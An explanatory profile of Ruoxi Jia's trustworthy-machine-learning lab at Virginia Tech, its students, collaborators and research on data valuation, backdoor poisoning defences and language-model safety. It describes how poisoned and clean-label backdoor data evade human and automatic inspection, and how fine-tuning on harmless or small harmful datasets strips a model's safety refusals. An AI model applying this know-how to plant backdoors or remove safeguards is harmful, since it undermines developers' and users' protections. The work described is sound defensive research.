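# Ruoxi Jia's Students and Collaborators and Their Influence on Trustworthy Machine Learning

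## The people in and around the lab, 2018 to 2026

Ruoxi Jia is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Virginia Tech in Blacksburg, Virginia, where she directs the Responsible Data Science Lab. The lab works on trustworthy machine learning, the study of whether systems that learn from examples are secure, private and reliable. It focuses on how those examples make a model better, worse or unsafe. Jia's doctoral students do much of this work, as do a Princeton University student she has mentored since 2020 and a handful of senior researchers at Virginia Tech and elsewhere.

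Training data are the examples from which a model learns. Data valuation scores each training example by how much it helps or harms the trained model. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Virginia Tech's *Enabling Responsible Data Science*, an early profile of Jia, gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, and poisoning is a common way to create one. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Safety alignment trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decline harmful requests while staying helpful. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-aligned model to answer a request it should refuse.

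### From building sensors to training data

Jia earned a bachelor's degree in microelectronics at Peking University in 2013 and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018. In her doctoral research, she analysed sensor readings so that lighting and air conditioning in buildings could run more efficiently. One of her case studies was a home that adjusts its temperature according to whether anyone is in. According to a 2017 Stanford University profile, she also worked in the building technology division of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

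The sensors made Jia uneasy. She told Virginia Tech that anyone who can see when people are in a building can also infer their habits, interests and relationships. Privacy was already part of her dissertation research, and it led her to the wider question of what happens to data once a learning system has it. She stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral fellow in computer science from 2018 to 2020, according to Virginia Tech, and did her first work on data valuation in those years.

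She joined Virginia Tech in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Sanghani Center, the university's institute for artificial intelligence and data analytics, announced her arrival with a call for students willing to start remotely. At the time, she was teaching a course on trustworthy machine learning and working on the algorithms a market in data would need.

Jia's early programme at Virginia Tech covered privacy, attacks on models, watermarks that protect a model from copying, and data pricing. Her account of machine-learning security connects much of this work. She told Virginia Tech that an engineer can draw a boundary between a traditional computer system and the outside world, but a machine-learning system takes its most important ingredient, data, from outside. Whoever supplies the data therefore has some power over the model. Useful contributors and attackers both change a model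 through its examples, so a lab that can measure an example's effect can use that measurement to pay contributors and detect attackers. Pricing data is also difficult because several parties can copy and use the same data at once, and its value depends on how and when they use it.

In May 2026 Virginia Tech gave Jia its award for excellence in graduate advising and made her a faculty fellow. Her statement in Virginia Tech's *2026 Advising Award Winners* (2026) describes students who arrive unsure of their abilities and leave as researchers who mentor undergraduates, because she helped them find "questions worth asking and the courage to pursue them". The citation in Virginia Tech's *Congratulations, Dean's Award Recipients!* credits her work with influencing industry practice, federal guidelines and emerging legislation on AI safety, though it names no guideline or bill.

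### The doctoral students

Yi Zeng told the Sanghani Center (2021) that he already knew of Jia's work at Berkeley when, as a master's student at the University of California San Diego, he searched the web for doctoral programmes and found her page at Virginia Tech. Until then his approach to security had been mostly experimental, and it had won him a best-paper award in 2020 for a defence against inputs that fool image classifiers. By 2021 he distrusted that approach. He said that attackers who know the pattern of a defence can often design attacks that get around it, and he thought the field would need much more theory.

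Zeng worked first on backdoors in image models and then on language models. He was second author of the October 2023 study that found fine-tuning can weaken safety alignment. He received his doctorate in spring 2025 with the dissertation *Understanding and Mitigating Data-Centric Vulnerabilities in Modern AI Systems*, a year earlier than the Sanghani Center had projected in 2021. He said that year that he hoped to continue with a more academic focus, but it is unclear whether he has. The center's graduation notice (2025) lists no next post, and a search elsewhere found none.

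DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, numbers researchers who share a name and lists the Virginia Tech graduate as *Yi Zeng 0005*. That entry also includes the International AI Safety Report, a large assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and two later updates to it. The Yi Zeng who worked on that report is a different researcher, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has his own DBLP entry. Measuring the lab's reach without correcting this error would wrongly credit its graduate, who studied backdoors, with advising on an intergovernmental report.

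Si Chen received her doctorate in the same spring. Her dissertation, *Evolving Threats and Defenses in Machine Learning Focus on Model Inversion and Beyond*, grew out of one of the first problems Jia's group studied at Virginia Tech. In a model inversion attack, someone who has a trained model uses its parameters to reconstruct the training data, which can include private photographs if the model recognizes faces. Virginia Tech credits the group with first showing that such attacks work on deep neural networks as well as simpler models. Chen also wrote a 2023 paper with Zeng, Jia and others on using inversion defensively, to generate substitute data for removing a backdoor when the defender has none of the original kind. She later studied jailbreaks as well. The Sanghani Center reported that she would join Salesforce in Palo Alto, California, as a machine learning research engineer after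 graduating.

Feiyang Kang and Hoang Anh Just work on data valuation in the lab. They were joint first authors on LAVA, a 2023 method that values data before anyone has chosen a learning algorithm. Just studies the fair valuation of individual examples and the robustness of models. Kang studies how data drift away from the data a model was trained on, and uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. Their profiles at the university's Sanghani Center still described both as Jia's doctoral students in July 2026 (*Feiyang Kang*) and August 2026 (*Hoang Anh Just*).

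Profile pages like these often go unrevised for a while after a student leaves. The evidence for Kang is better because he was first author of two preprints with Jia in April and June 2026, one on the skills that models acquire and the other on whether AI agents can take over choosing data. There is no comparably recent evidence for Just.

Myeongseob Ko may have finished his degree. A May 2025 profile said he had been working with Jia for four years and projected that he would graduate in spring 2026 (Sanghani Center, 2025). The center's page *Myeongseob Ko* still listed him as a student in May 2026, and no announcement of his degree has turned up. The center's list of summer and autumn graduates included none of Jia's students, but it was a selection (Sanghani Center, 2025). Ko works on machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular material without damaging its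 other abilities. He presented a 2024 paper on unlearning in text-to-image models at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

Tran Huynh was one of two newer students who joined when language models were already the lab's main safety concern. She began her doctorate in August 2024 and expects to finish in 2029. She had already published two papers on backdoor attacks that year with other collaborators. She had also worked with Zeng and Jia on a method for removing backdoors from language models, released as a preprint two months before she enrolled. Huynh now lists personalised safety among her subjects, meaning how far a model's refusals can vary with the person using it. Sanghani Center's *Tran Huynh* confirms that Jia is her adviser and also lists the security of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools.

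Mahavir Dabas is Jia's student, according to the Sanghani Center's *Mahavir Dabas*. He took his master's degree at Virginia Tech and started his doctorate there in May 2025. That month a conference accepted his paper on over-refusal, the tendency of safety-aligned models to refuse harmless requests. Chen was among the co-authors. Dabas has since published on jailbreaks with Huynh, and on agents whose stored memories lead them to misuse their tools. He and Huynh both took part in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a university competition in AI security.

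It is unclear whether Minzhou Pan was Jia's doctoral student. *ASSET*, a 2023 paper by Pan, Zeng and colleagues on detecting poisoned training data, lists Pan at Virginia Tech. Slides on the paper from a Northeastern University course that autumn give a Northeastern email address for Pan. Xue Lin, another of the paper's authors, was at Northeastern, which could explain a move there. No public page seems to name Jia as Pan's doctoral adviser, so it is safer to call Pan a former member of the Virginia Tech group who continued to work with it. Pan was first author of a 2024 paper on image watermarks, with Zeng, Lin and Jia among the co-authors.

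### Jiachen T. Wang, a student at Princeton

Jiachen T. Wang, the person most closely tied to the lab's recent work on data, has never been Jia's doctoral student. Wang first worked with Jia remotely, as a visiting student at Berkeley from May to August 2020, on a data valuation project supervised by Jia and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song. At the time, Wang was a master's student at Harvard, writing a thesis under Salil Vadhan on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a computation can reveal about any one person. Wang spent the summer of 2021 as Jia's research assistant at Virginia Tech and began a doctorate at Princeton under Prateek Mittal that September.

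The collaboration outlasted all these moves. Wang's CV lists 18 papers with Wang as a leading or significant contributor. Jia co-wrote 15 of them and Mittal eight. Three of the 15 with Jia date from before Wang went to Princeton. Authorship doesn't measure supervision exactly, and Mittal is the adviser of record, so it would be wrong to call Wang a product of the Virginia Tech lab. But an account of only Jia's formal advisees would miss most of the group's later research on data valuation.

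Wang, whom Jia began mentoring in 2020, has in turn mentored other students. They include Tianji Yang, an undergraduate in 2023 who was second author of a paper with Wang and Jia the next year, and, since 2025, Dabas, the lab's newest doctoral student. In 2025 Wang was also lead organiser of a workshop on data problems in large models, with Jia, Song, Kang and Just among the other organisers.

Wang began a student post at Google Research in March 2025, working on data for Gemini, the company's family of AI models. The CV lists May 2026 as the end date, which was probably planned, since the latest dated talk on the CV is from October 2025. In January 2026, Wang's homepage described Wang as a final-year student who was still at Google and looking for a job. No later record of a degree or a new post was found.

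Wang's earlier papers appeared under the name Tianhao Wang, which other researchers share, including a professor at the University of Virginia. DBLP lists Wang as "Tianhao Wang" on the conference version of LAVA and "Jiachen T. Wang" on its preprint.

### The senior collaborators

Dawn Song, who works on computer security and machine learning, has collaborated on the group's research since before the lab at Virginia Tech existed. In 2020 she, Jia and Wang wrote about valuing data in federated learning, where many owners train a shared model without pooling their data. In 2025 Song, Jia, Wang, Kang and others argued that the people who generate data need better terms from the companies that use it. Song is also an author of Kang's June 2026 preprint on agents that choose data. She works with the group on safety as well, often alongside Bo Li.

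Li's part is narrower, and almost all of it concerns language models. In 2024, Li worked with Zeng, Song and Jia on a filter for harmful content, on removing backdoors from language models, and on a safety test whose categories come from government regulations and company policies. Machine-learning papers usually list the senior researcher last, which is Li on the filter and test papers and Jia on the backdoor paper. The filter and the test are better described as joint work between two groups, connected through Zeng, than as output of Jia's lab.

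Mittal has published in both halves of the group's work, with Wang and Jia on differential privacy and data valuation, and with Zeng and Jia on the safety of language models. Peter Henderson, also at Princeton, works on machine learning as well as law and policy, and his papers with the group lean towards the latter. He and Mittal were the two senior Princeton authors on the fine-tuning study, whose first author, Xiangyu Qi, was a Princeton student. The team then turned its findings into a policy brief on the risks of customising models, which appears on the *Yi Zeng* page of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Henderson, Zeng and Jia also co-wrote, with many others, a 2024 paper calling for legal protection for researchers who test companies' AI systems for flaws.

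Ming Jin is the nearest of the collaborators, a colleague in Jia's department who became a faculty fellow on the same day she did. He has worked with her students since 2021, on data quality, backdoor removal and LAVA, and more recently with Dabas and Huynh on jailbreaks. He runs a separate lab, and some of its research is closely related to Jia's. One of his students, Bilgehan Sel, worked with researchers at the AI company Anthropic to show that a customer can fine-tune a leading model to produce harmful output with little loss of reasoning ability, he told Virginia Tech. Jin's other main interest is critical infrastructure, and his team has put an AI system for detecting cyberattacks into a working power substation. In 2025 he, Jia and Zeng, with others, published a defence of electricity grids against data poisoning, a return for Jia to the sensors and control systems she studied as a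 doctoral student.

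## Finding harmful and valuable training data, 2019 to 2023

Jia's early work on data valuation grew partly out of a plan to pay patients for the use of their medical records. In a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital, patients uploaded encrypted records to a shared store. A buyer could choose some of the records, train a model on them and pay the patients. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) studied how to divide such payments. A fair division requires an estimate of how much each record helped or harmed the model.

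### Sharing credit among examples

The simplest way to estimate a training example's value is to train the model with and without it and compare accuracy on separate test data. This leave-one-out score is misleading when the training set holds two copies of a useful record, because removing either one barely changes the accuracy and both copies score close to zero.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, deals with this by looking at groups of every size. Suppose the examples join the training set one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in accuracy when it joins. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining:

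$$s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here D is the full set of N examples, S is any group that leaves out example i, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S.

Suppose there are three training examples, A, B and C. With no data, the model guesses and gets 50% right. Trained on one example, it gets 60% with A or B and 50% with C. Trained on two, it gets 62% with A and B, 70% with A and C, and 60% with B and C. Trained on all three, it gets 74%.

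| Example | Gain when first | Gain after one other | Gain when last | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 after B, 20 after C | 14 | 11.67 | 11.5 | 14 |
| B | 10 | 2 after A, 10 after C | 4 | 6.67 | 6.5 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 after A, 0 after B | 12 | 5.67 | 5.5 | 12 |

The Shapley value gives a weight of one third each to the gain from being added first and the gain from being added last, and one sixth to each of the two gains in between. The three Shapley values add up to 24, the full gain from 50 to 74. The Banzhaf value, an alternative from the study of voting power, weights all four gains equally, and its three values add up to 23.5. Leave-one-out uses only the last gain and ranks C above B, although C is useless without A.

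Jia and colleagues chose the Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets several conditions at once. It divides the whole gain among the training examples, gives equal contributors equal value, and gives no value to an example that never changes the result. An example's value across several tasks is also the sum of its values for each task.

Meeting those conditions takes a lot of computation. Three examples require eight accuracy figures, while thirty require more than a billion, and each figure normally means training another model. Sampling random orders of the examples reduces this number, but it still grows slightly faster than the number of examples.

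### The nearest-neighbour shortcut

Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by valuing data for a model that needs no training. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its examples and labels a new input according to the K stored examples most like it. They scored each group of examples by the share of the group's K nearest neighbours to a test input that had the right label.

Their method sorts the training examples by distance from the test input and starts with the farthest, number N. That example gets 1/N if its label is right and zero if it is wrong. Each nearer example then gets the value of the one just beyond it, plus a correction:

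$$s_i=s_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

where c is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The correction is this simple because two examples next to each other in the sorted list are nearly interchangeable. Swapping one for the other changes a group's score only if one label is right and the other wrong, and if the group has fewer than K closer examples. A formula can count those groups without visiting them. With K = 1 and three examples whose labels are right, wrong and right from nearest to farthest, the values come out at 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The mislabelled example gets a negative value.

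Nearly all the remaining computation is sorting. For one test input, the exact calculation took 0.78 seconds on 60,000 images and about 203 seconds on 10 million. An approximate version, which looks only for close neighbours, took 44 seconds on the 10 million images.

These values apply only to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a buyer may want a different model. Jia and colleagues brought the classifier's accuracy closer to that of other models by giving it features from a trained image network. It then got 80 to 83% right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 87% for logistic regression, a common statistical classifier. The shortcut also suits a market in which each seller owns one record. When sellers own several each, the time needed to compute exact values grows as the number of sellers raised to the power K, the number of neighbours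 the classifier uses.

*A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) corrected how the 2019 formula scored very small groups. The formula divided by K even when a group had fewer than K members, which understated the group's accuracy. The corrected version takes about as much computation and was better at finding mislabelled examples on most datasets Wang and Jia tried. Wang, Jia and others later computed Shapley values for neural networks during a single training run.

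### Values that survive a second run

With neural networks, the accuracy figures are unreliable. Most networks learn from small random batches of examples, so two training runs on the same data give slightly different models. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, valued CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Payments to data sellers based on either of the first two methods would depend largely on luck.

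The weights explain the difference. The Shapley formula gives every group size the same total weight, however many groups there are of that size. With 20 examples, the single empty group counts for a twentieth of an example's value, while 92,378 groups of nine share another twentieth. One unlucky result in a heavily weighted group can therefore reorder the examples. The Banzhaf value is a plain average over all groups:

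$$b_i=\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

No group counts for more than any other, so random errors tend to cancel.

Wang and Jia formalized this with a safety margin, the smallest total error in the accuracy figures that could reverse a clearly ordered pair of examples. They proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any rule that keeps all of Shapley's conditions except the one about sharing out the whole gain. By their formulas, its margin is about 39 times the Shapley value's with 20 examples, and the ratio grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. A pair is clearly ordered only if one example raises accuracy more than the other, on average, at every group size. In the worked example, only the pair A and C meets this condition.

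The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate. An example's value is the average accuracy of models trained on random groups that include it minus the average for groups that do not, so each trained model helps to value every example.

The main experiments covered 13 datasets. When Wang and Jia trained networks by sampling high-value examples more often, the Banzhaf weights gave the best or tied-best accuracy on 11. The Banzhaf value was less successful at detecting wrong labels. When they flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the lowest-valued 10% of the examples, it came first on only six datasets. Its score on CIFAR-10 was 0.22, compared with about 0.10 for random flagging. The Shapley value did clearly better on several of the smaller datasets. The experiments therefore support the claim that the Banzhaf value is stable more strongly than any general claim that it finds bad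 data.

### LAVA and the cost of moving data

Both values still depend on the chosen learning algorithm, but a buyer often has to price data before choosing one. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) replaces accuracy with a measure of how far the training set is from a trusted validation set, a smaller collection that represents the task.

The measure comes from optimal transport. Each training example is like a small pile of earth, and each validation example is like a hole of fixed size. The distance between the two sets is the least total work needed to fill the holes. Moving earth between two examples takes more work if their features differ, and still more if their labels belong to dissimilar classes. LAVA measures the gap between two classes by the optimal transport distance between their images. A picture of a cat labeled "airplane" therefore takes a lot of work to move, because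 it looks unlike the other images with that label.

Just and colleagues proved that a model's validation error is at most the sum of its training error, a multiple of this distance, and a remainder. The proof assumes that small changes in an input cause only limited changes in the model's output, and that nearby inputs mostly share a label. To value an example, LAVA calculates how much the distance would change if that example had slightly more weight and the others slightly less. An example gets a low value if giving it more weight increases the distance. The standard method of calculating the distance also produces these rates of change, so one calculation values the whole dataset.

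LAVA values data without training a model on it, but in the experiments Just and colleagues trained one network on 10,000 clean validation images to turn pictures into features the method could compare.

Their backdoor test used 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, of which 2,500 carried a small square and the false label "airplane". The lowest-valued fifth of the images contained at least 80% of the poisoned ones. That is a strong detection result, but a defender who deleted that fifth to clean the dataset could lose up to 8,000 good images. LAVA did better with heavy visual noise, finding all 12,500 spoiled images among the first 15,000 it picked out. It was much less accurate when the wrong images resembled the right ones. When the researchers hid deer among trucks, 94% of the first 500 images flagged were deer, but when they hid cats among dogs, only about 45% were cats.

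Just and colleagues warned that poisoned data designed to resemble clean data might escape detection, and that a buyer and seller may not have a validation set to share. *KAIROS* (2025), which proposes a rival method, describes memory as a bottleneck for LAVA on large datasets and cites later work to relieve it.

### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

Scoring examples is no help to someone who has only the finished model. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, dealt with a defender who suspects a backdoor in an image classifier and has a small set of clean images, but does not know the trigger or the class it leads to. They treated the repair as a two-level optimisation, with an inner search for the worst case inside an outer search for the model that best withstands it:

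$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner search is for δ, the one pattern of limited size that causes the most errors when added to all n clean images. It has to be a single pattern because a trigger works the same way on every image. L measures the error against each image's correct label, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's target.

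The outer step then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, so that the model labels the images correctly despite the pattern, and the two steps repeat. A simple version treats the pattern as fixed during the outer step, ignoring that changing the model also changes which pattern is worst. When Zeng and colleagues ran this version 20 times, it was slow and erratic.

The implicit gradient puts that effect back. Write H for the average error in the formula above. The full direction of change for the model is then

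$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta H+\Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H$$

The first term is the ordinary update with the pattern held fixed. The second accounts for how the pattern would shift as the model changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated that shift from the curvature of the error around the current pattern, so they did not have to store every step of the inner search. The second term vanishes when the inner search reaches a perfect solution. It matters in practice because real searches stop early, but the curvature formula is then also only an approximation.

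They tested the method, called I-BAU, on small image networks, with a fifth of the training images poisoned and 5,000 clean images for the defender. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU cut the success rates of seven triggers from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%, where chance is 10%. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by one to three percentage points. On a set of German road signs, it cut the same triggers' success rates to about 5% or less. With 100 clean images, it still cut one trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to 4%, but accuracy dropped from 85% to 77%.

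Older defences often did slightly better against one trigger but failed badly against another, so I-BAU's advantage was mainly its consistency. I-BAU did worst against a trigger spread smoothly over the whole image, which still worked 18% of the time after treatment, compared with 9% after pruning the network, an older defence. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues also stopped I-BAU when accuracy had fallen about as far as it had under the best rival. This made the comparison fair, but a defender in practice has no such signal for when to stop. The group later applied the two-level approach to language models in a method called BEEAR.

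### Where the clean images come from

The group's follow-up paper, *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), revealed I-BAU's most serious weakness by testing what happens when a few poisoned images slip into the defender's supposedly clean set. With 1,000 clean road signs, I-BAU cut a trigger's success rate from 97% to 13%, but the trigger still worked 82% of the time when eight of the 1,000 images were poisoned. Another defence, which detects poisoned images by their frequency patterns, went from catching almost all of them to catching 3% after one poisoned image entered its set of 100.

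People could not reliably supply the clean images either. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the labels and 11% when it changed both label and picture. When it changed only the picture, they missed more than 86%, close to what guessing would give. The wider tests included an attack of this last type, the group's own Narcissus, which leaves every label correct and so gives a reviewer little to notice. The five automatic methods that Zeng and colleagues tried were inconsistent, and some chose worse sets than random selection did.

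Meta-Sift relies on poisoned examples being different from clean ones, so a model trained only on clean images should do badly on the poisoned ones. The method looks for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has the largest error on the other. This is another two-level problem, in which the inner step trains the model and the outer step changes the split to increase that error.

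Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. A small network sets the weight from the model's error on that image, and training adjusts the network and the model together in one pass through the data. Zeng and colleagues repeated this several times on randomly cropped, rotated and blurred images and averaged the weights. The images with the highest weights in each class became the clean set.

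On CIFAR-10, none of the 1,000 chosen images were poisoned under any of the 12 attacks. The same was true for three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, under nine attacks. With the chosen images, the frequency-based detector caught 88.5% of the images poisoned by one common attack, compared to 89.3% with a clean set and 45% with a random set.

Much of Meta-Sift's reliability comes from selecting only a small set of images. Precision falls as the requested set grows, but most defences need fewer than 1,000 clean images. On the road signs, precision stayed high up to about 2,000 images against Narcissus. Meta-Sift also assumes that most of the data are clean and that poisoned data are detectably different, and a future attack could be designed to break the second assumption.

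### Software and data markets

The valuation methods have spread furthest through pyDVL, a free Python library from appliedAI, a German AI organisation. Wang's CV lists both Data Banzhaf and LAVA among the methods in appliedAI's software, but the library's own pages confirm only Data Banzhaf. On its *pyDVL* page for version 0.3.0, appliedAI credited the library's exact nearest-neighbour values to Jia's 2019 work and promised Data Banzhaf soon. A later appliedAI page lists Data Banzhaf as finished and LAVA as under way or planned. According to the package page for version 0.10.0, pyDVL concentrates on methods that depend on a particular model, a dependence LAVA was built to avoid.

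The nearest-neighbour method has the clearest practical use. CLIMB, a tool for building predictive models in medicine, uses pyDVL to calculate Shapley values with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Cleanlab's *data_valuation* documentation describes a similar function, which uses ten neighbours by default. Outside the group, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) combined its two main ideas in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, which calculates Banzhaf values for the simplest nearest-neighbour classifier in time proportional to the number of examples.

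According to Wang's CV, PISTIS, a European project to build a platform on which organisations can share and sell data, adopted the 2023 nearest-neighbour note in its technical design. The CV is so far the only evidence of this. PISTIS has 31 partners from eleven countries, and its coordinator, Fraunhofer FOKUS, expected it to run until June 2026. The project does include valuation. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists a "Data Valuation, Sharing and Trading Framework" among its results, and the Spanish technology centre Eurecat is responsible for the valuation components. But Eurecat's page on PISTIS does not mention the note, and it describes recommending a suitable value for data on sale, which need not involve scoring individual training examples.

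## The safety of language models, from October 2023

Jia's group built its defences for image models to detect tampered data. In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), a joint study with Princeton, found that harmless data could also make a model unsafe. Two chat models answered harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on popular collections of everyday instructions.

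Zeng co-led the study with Qi and another Princeton researcher, Tinghao Xie. Jia was the other Virginia Tech author, and Pin-Yu Chen came from IBM Research. Henderson was listed at Stanford on the preprint and at Princeton on the version published in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

The two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's online service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The researchers kept the models' standing instructions the same before and after fine-tuning, so any change in the ratings came from the training.

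Two of the harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain general instructions with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss pictures, was suitable only for the Llama model. Training made one pass through the data for each model and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

| Model | Harmless dataset | Average harm score, before → after | Share of answers rated 5, before → after |
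|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 1.05 → 1.95 | 0% → 18.8% |

Small datasets designed to undo safety alignment did much more damage, and both models then answered most of the harmful requests.

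Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why training on harmless data can make a model less safe. The model may lose its safety alignment as it learns something new, or training on helpful answers may make it less likely to refuse. Larger learning rates and smaller batches, which make each update bigger or noisier, generally made the problem worse. The damage also varied by type of harm, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories.

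Filtering customers' data cannot prevent this, because harmless data contain nothing to flag. Adding examples of refusals helped only partly. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. The team told OpenAI about its results before publication.

Later experiments confirm the effect but show that its size depends heavily on the training data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) put the same 330 requests to three newer open models and used a different automatic judge. The share of harmful answers rose by 2 to 29 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and harmless dataset. For every model, training on school maths problems caused the smallest increase and training on summaries of chat conversations caused the largest.

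Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* that training the language model Qwen2.5 to sort news stories by topic barely reduced its safety. The share of its answers that were harmful rose from 7% to 8% on one test and fell slightly on two others. Developers therefore have to test a customised model to know whether it is still safe, even when the training data is harmless.

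### Repairing a model with one example

Jiawen Zhang of Zhejiang University led two January 2026 papers on repairs, including *Safety at One Shot*, with Jia as last author. Both papers start from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would increase its error fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the error.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the gradient for refusing a harmful request and split it, layer by layer, into separate directions ranked by strength. A gradient is low-rank when a few of these directions account for nearly all of it. The share held by the strongest k directions is

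$$\mathrm{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

where σ is the strength of each direction. The strongest 20 held 86% of the gradient in Llama 2 and between 92% and 95% in three newer models.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a short example on any subject can give each weight matrix at most one independent direction per token (a word or piece of a word). The overlap between examples is stronger evidence. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the directions from a single general refusal scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against those from the whole set of safety examples. The strongest directions were also nearly opposite to the gradients from harmful training. Training on one refusal can therefore move a damaged model back in much the same direction as training on hundreds.

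To repair a model after fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues trained it for ten passes on a single refusal, an answer declining to explain how to get past security checks. They chose this refusal from 256 candidates by searching for an example that would make the repaired model act like the original on harmful requests and like the fine-tuned model on the customer's task.

The results below are for models fine-tuned on harmless chat summaries.

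| Model | Harmful answers, original | After fine-tuning | After repair | Task score, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 62.4 → 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 73.9 → 73.6 |

The repair worked about as well when the training data also included 100 harmful examples. But it only restores a model to roughly its original level of safety, and the repaired Mistral still answered nearly a fifth of the harmful requests.

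The choice of example also matters. On a Llama 2 model trained on harmful data, three general refusals each cut the rate of harmful answers from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. More safety examples added little safety and reduced performance on the customer's task. On GPT-4.1, the repair cut harmful answers from 12.4% to zero, but it used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts. Zhang and colleagues tried several attacks, including one that planted a harmful answer to the question used in the repair, but they left a fuller study of attackers who adapt to the method for later.

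### Removing the conflict during training

The companion paper, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), presents a method called SPF that tries to prevent the damage instead. The paper reports that the gradients for a customer's task spread over many more directions than the safety gradients, and that the two often conflict. When they do, a training step that improves performance on the task also makes the model less likely to refuse. SPF removes the part of each step that conflicts with the safety gradients.

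The simplest case has a task gradient g and one safety direction u of length 1:

$$g'=g-\min(0,\;g\cdot u)\,u$$

If g and u agree, g stays the same. If g is (3, −2) and u is (0, 1), they conflict, and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model keeps learning the task along the first axis and stops undoing its refusals along the second. SPF makes this correction with a small set of safety directions estimated from a single example. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that it recovers nearly all of the original safety with little or no loss on the task, and they prove a limit on how far safety can drift.

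*SafeGrad* (2025) had proposed correcting conflicting gradients for safe fine-tuning five months before SPF. SPF mainly adds the claim that one example is enough to find the directions worth protecting. *NeuronGuard* (2026) later used a version that chooses at random whether to correct the task gradient or the safety gradient, so that the same one isn't corrected every time.

### Is there a separate place for safety?

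Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give the best reason to doubt this family of methods. They subtracted a model's parameters before alignment from its parameters after alignment, and took the strongest directions of the difference as the ones supposed to encode safety. They then fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the parameter change that lay along those directions.

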